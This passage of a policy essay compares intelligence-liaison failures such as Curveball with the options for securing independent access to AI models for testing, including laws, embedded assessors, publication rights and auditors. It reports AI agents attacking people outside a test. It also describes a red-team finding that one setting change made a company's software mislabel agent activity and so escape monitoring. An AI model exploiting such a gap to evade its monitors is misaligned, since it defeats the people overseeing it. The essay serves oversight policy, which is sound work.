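An honest summary of this kind would have told readers of the October 2002 estimate that nearly all the reports on Iraq's mobile plants came from one man whom the CIA had never questioned. The directive "strongly" encourages such a summary but does not require one. Analysts must also base their description of a secret source on the original report. If the partner service left out the man's drinking or contradictions, the description may too, unless the analysts learn of them elsewhere.

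An agency that discovers a fabrication has to recall the report and warn everyone who used it. The DIA failed to do this in 2002 with the source supplied by the Iraqi National Congress. The directive should make recalls easier because it requires every citation to carry an identifier that leads back to the original report, so an agency can in principle trace which of its papers relied on a source it has withdrawn.

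There is little public evidence on how well these reforms have worked. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence still lists the sourcing rules in its *Intelligence Community Directives*, but the listing doesn't show how carefully analysts follow them. The Congressional Research Service says the lessons of Curveball have reduced the risk of a repeat, but gives no figures. Successes would be hard to see because agencies rarely announce that they have turned away a fabricator.

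The best-known later case is discouraging. In 2009, a poorly vetted source supplied by Jordan carried out the bombing at Khost. Better endnotes could not have stopped him, and he was able to kill CIA officers because they had direct access to him. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, concluded that the agency had to manage information sharing with other services more carefully.

### The choices for AI testing

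Most of these remedies have a rough counterpart in AI testing. The table shows how each option rates on access, control and chill, the three points on which the comparison with intelligence liaison depends.

| Option | What testers can examine | Who controls the conditions | Less reason to soften criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to submit models | The model, and anything else the law names | Legislators | Yes, though testers still benefit from willing help |
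| Publication rights agreed in advance | No more than before | Both sides, before they know the results | Partly, but the developer can refuse the next test |
| Assessors embedded in the company | Internal systems, staff and documents | Mostly the developer | No, and friendships may add a reason |
| Testing public models without permission | All of an open-weight model, but only the public version of a closed one | Mostly the tester | Yes, unless the tester also wants the company's unreleased models |
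| Joint work among governments | Only what at least one of them can obtain | The governments, within the developers' terms | Partly, because a developer would find it harder to shut out a group |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the contract or law allows | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | It depends who chooses and pays them |

### A legal duty to submit models

The British government has neither proposed nor ruled out a testing law. The debate became more urgent in August 2026, after AISI reported that AI agents had attacked people outside a test. eWeek suggested that further incidents would strengthen the case for a law.

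A legal duty to submit models would mainly reduce the chilling effect on testers, since a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. The government would also lose some flexibility. AISI can now agree informally with each company on what to test, but a law would have to define in advance which systems it covered, and developers could dispute the definition.

The European Union already has a law that grants some of this power. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and to request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can do this to investigate risks on a European scale, or when the information from the company is not enough to judge whether it is complying. A company that refuses access can face a fine. The article covers investigations of particular models and doesn't oblige developers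 to submit every model before launch.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for such models must also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited a long time for Mythos 5, but it lacks the Commission's powers under the AI Act, so its wait does not show that those powers fail. Other European testers may still have to negotiate for access.

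### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessment comes closest to the American arrangement with Gehlen, because assessors who work inside a company can study its monitoring and security as well as its models.

The evaluator METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting caused Anthropic's software to mislabel an agent's activity, making the activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and testing the model from outside would probably not have revealed it.

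Assessors can also compare a company's documents with what its staff say and how its systems behave, though this takes time. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI that summer to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, but spent six. They still could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to stay permanently, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

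Sending an evaluator's staff to a developer burdens both sides. The developer has to vet and supervise the visitors, who may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work. A court could also demand the visitors' findings, as a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Rivals can avoid this legal risk by refusing visits. Evaluators have few qualified people, so anyone they send to one company is unavailable for other tests.

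Assessors who spend a long time at a developer can also make friends there and start hoping for a job. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and imposing a waiting period before they can join a developer. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised.

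The CIA paid for much of Gehlen's organisation and could threaten to stop, whereas METR has nothing comparable to withhold from Anthropic, which can end the arrangement. The US government stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, and it has legal authority over the companies. Embedded assessors in AI lack that authority, and so far they have come from private organisations, not from AISI or CAISI.

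### Agreeing publication rights in advance

If the two sides agree on the terms of publication before testing begins, the developer can't use bad results as a reason to demand new terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such terms for embedded assessors. The company could remove material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The later dispute over how much control Anthropic and OpenAI wanted suggests that such promises need to be in a contract.

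METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a good precedent because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for it and let METR publish without their approval. However, the report notes that it left out some supporting context without marking every omission.

Strong publication rights may make developers less willing to take part. Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise, an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but not hide the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause would make it easier for nervous companies to agree, but it could also encourage the self-censorship that publication rights are meant to prevent, because an assessor who wanted to publish any findings would have to keep the company from using it. They recommend instead that developers have no power to block publication.

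Publication terms are probably the easiest improvement for AISI, because the British government could add them to its memoranda with the three developers without passing a new law.

### Testing without permission

Daniel Byman, whose advice on unreliable allies Walsh quotes, wanted the United States to diversify its sources so that it never relied on a local ally alone. AI testers can do something similar by studying models they can access without asking for permission.

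With an open-weight model, testers get the deepest technical access and can publish their findings without conditions. CAISI already tests Chinese models this way. But the strongest models are usually closed, so a government that tested only open ones would learn about the most dangerous abilities months late.

Testers, like any customer, can also buy access to a closed model once it is on sale. The developer may still suspend the account of someone who attacks the model's safeguards, or threaten to sue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which would protect outside evaluators from such reprisals when they act in good faith. The report, which California's governor requested, treats this as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

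This testing starts too late to catch a flaw before launch, but testers can check whether a developer's earlier claims were true and warn people about a product.

### Sharing the work among governments

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, and several of them use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, as does the United States. Shared software saves money and makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test. Hurel and colleagues also recommend common definitions of access levels and common security rules, which would let several governments make the same request to a developer.

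But an institute that has the software still needs a model to run it on. If a developer gives its new model only to CAISI, the other institutes depend on CAISI for information about it. They may receive a finished summary without the raw results, which would put them in much the same position as the Americans who read German reports on Curveball.

Walsh found a related weakness in counterterrorism work within the European Union, where member states had created offices for exchanging intelligence but had few ways to check whether their partners were sharing everything relevant and keeping what they received secret. To avoid the same problem, members of a network of AI institutes would need to show one another their test records as well as their conclusions.

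Cooperation may also bring bargaining power. Webb's point about scarce suppliers can work in a tester's favour, because excluding an institute with skills that nobody else has means losing access to those skills. If AISI has more capacity than CAISI, as Miles Brundage says, that may have given Washington a reason to let Britain resume early testing in October, though no American official has publicly said so.

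### The White House Accord's auditors

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, developers promised to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had until the end of the month to do so.

Auditors could examine internal controls that AISI and CAISI rarely see. Whether they would report candidly depends on the terms they work under. Kalkar and colleagues write that in most outside evaluations so far, the developer has largely decided what the evaluators assess, who pays them and what the public learns. An auditor hired that way could depend on the developer for income as well as access. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate paying for an evaluation from carrying it out.

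American lawmakers have begun to set rules for auditors, some stricter than others. A California law passed in September 2026 lets qualified organisations earn an official designation but, unlike the Illinois audit law, does not require any developer to use an outside evaluator. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

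Frequent assessments matter because models change quickly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the model version and use that the evaluator examined. An annual audit could therefore be out of date for most of the year.

### What a law cannot obtain

A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make an engineer mention a weakness that nobody has asked about. Staff may speak less openly when assessors are present, and a company that knows when a visit is coming can tidy its records. Charnock and colleagues also point out that many of the events that should prompt a new assessment, such as a failed safeguard, are visible only inside the company. Assessors then rely on the developer to report them.

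Fines and surprise visits can discourage a company from withholding information, although surprise visits are hard to arrange in a building that holds many trade secrets. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend, gives testers another way to learn what management has left out. Even with these measures, withholding is harder to catch than lying, because a false statement gives testers something to check.

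A law can also do less when a company must obey another government. If the United States prohibited Anthropic from giving AISI a model, Parliament could fine the company or ban the model from sale in Britain, but it could not make the United States allow the test. A British testing law would not have helped in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to cut off all its customers.

A British law requiring companies to cooperate with AISI might have helped against the White House's informal request in September, because a company that wanted to cooperate could have told American officials that it had no choice. But a company that wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington could have launched the model everywhere except Britain. The European Union would be in a stronger position because it could close a larger market, but it would also have to choose between enforcing its rule and letting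 its citizens use the model.
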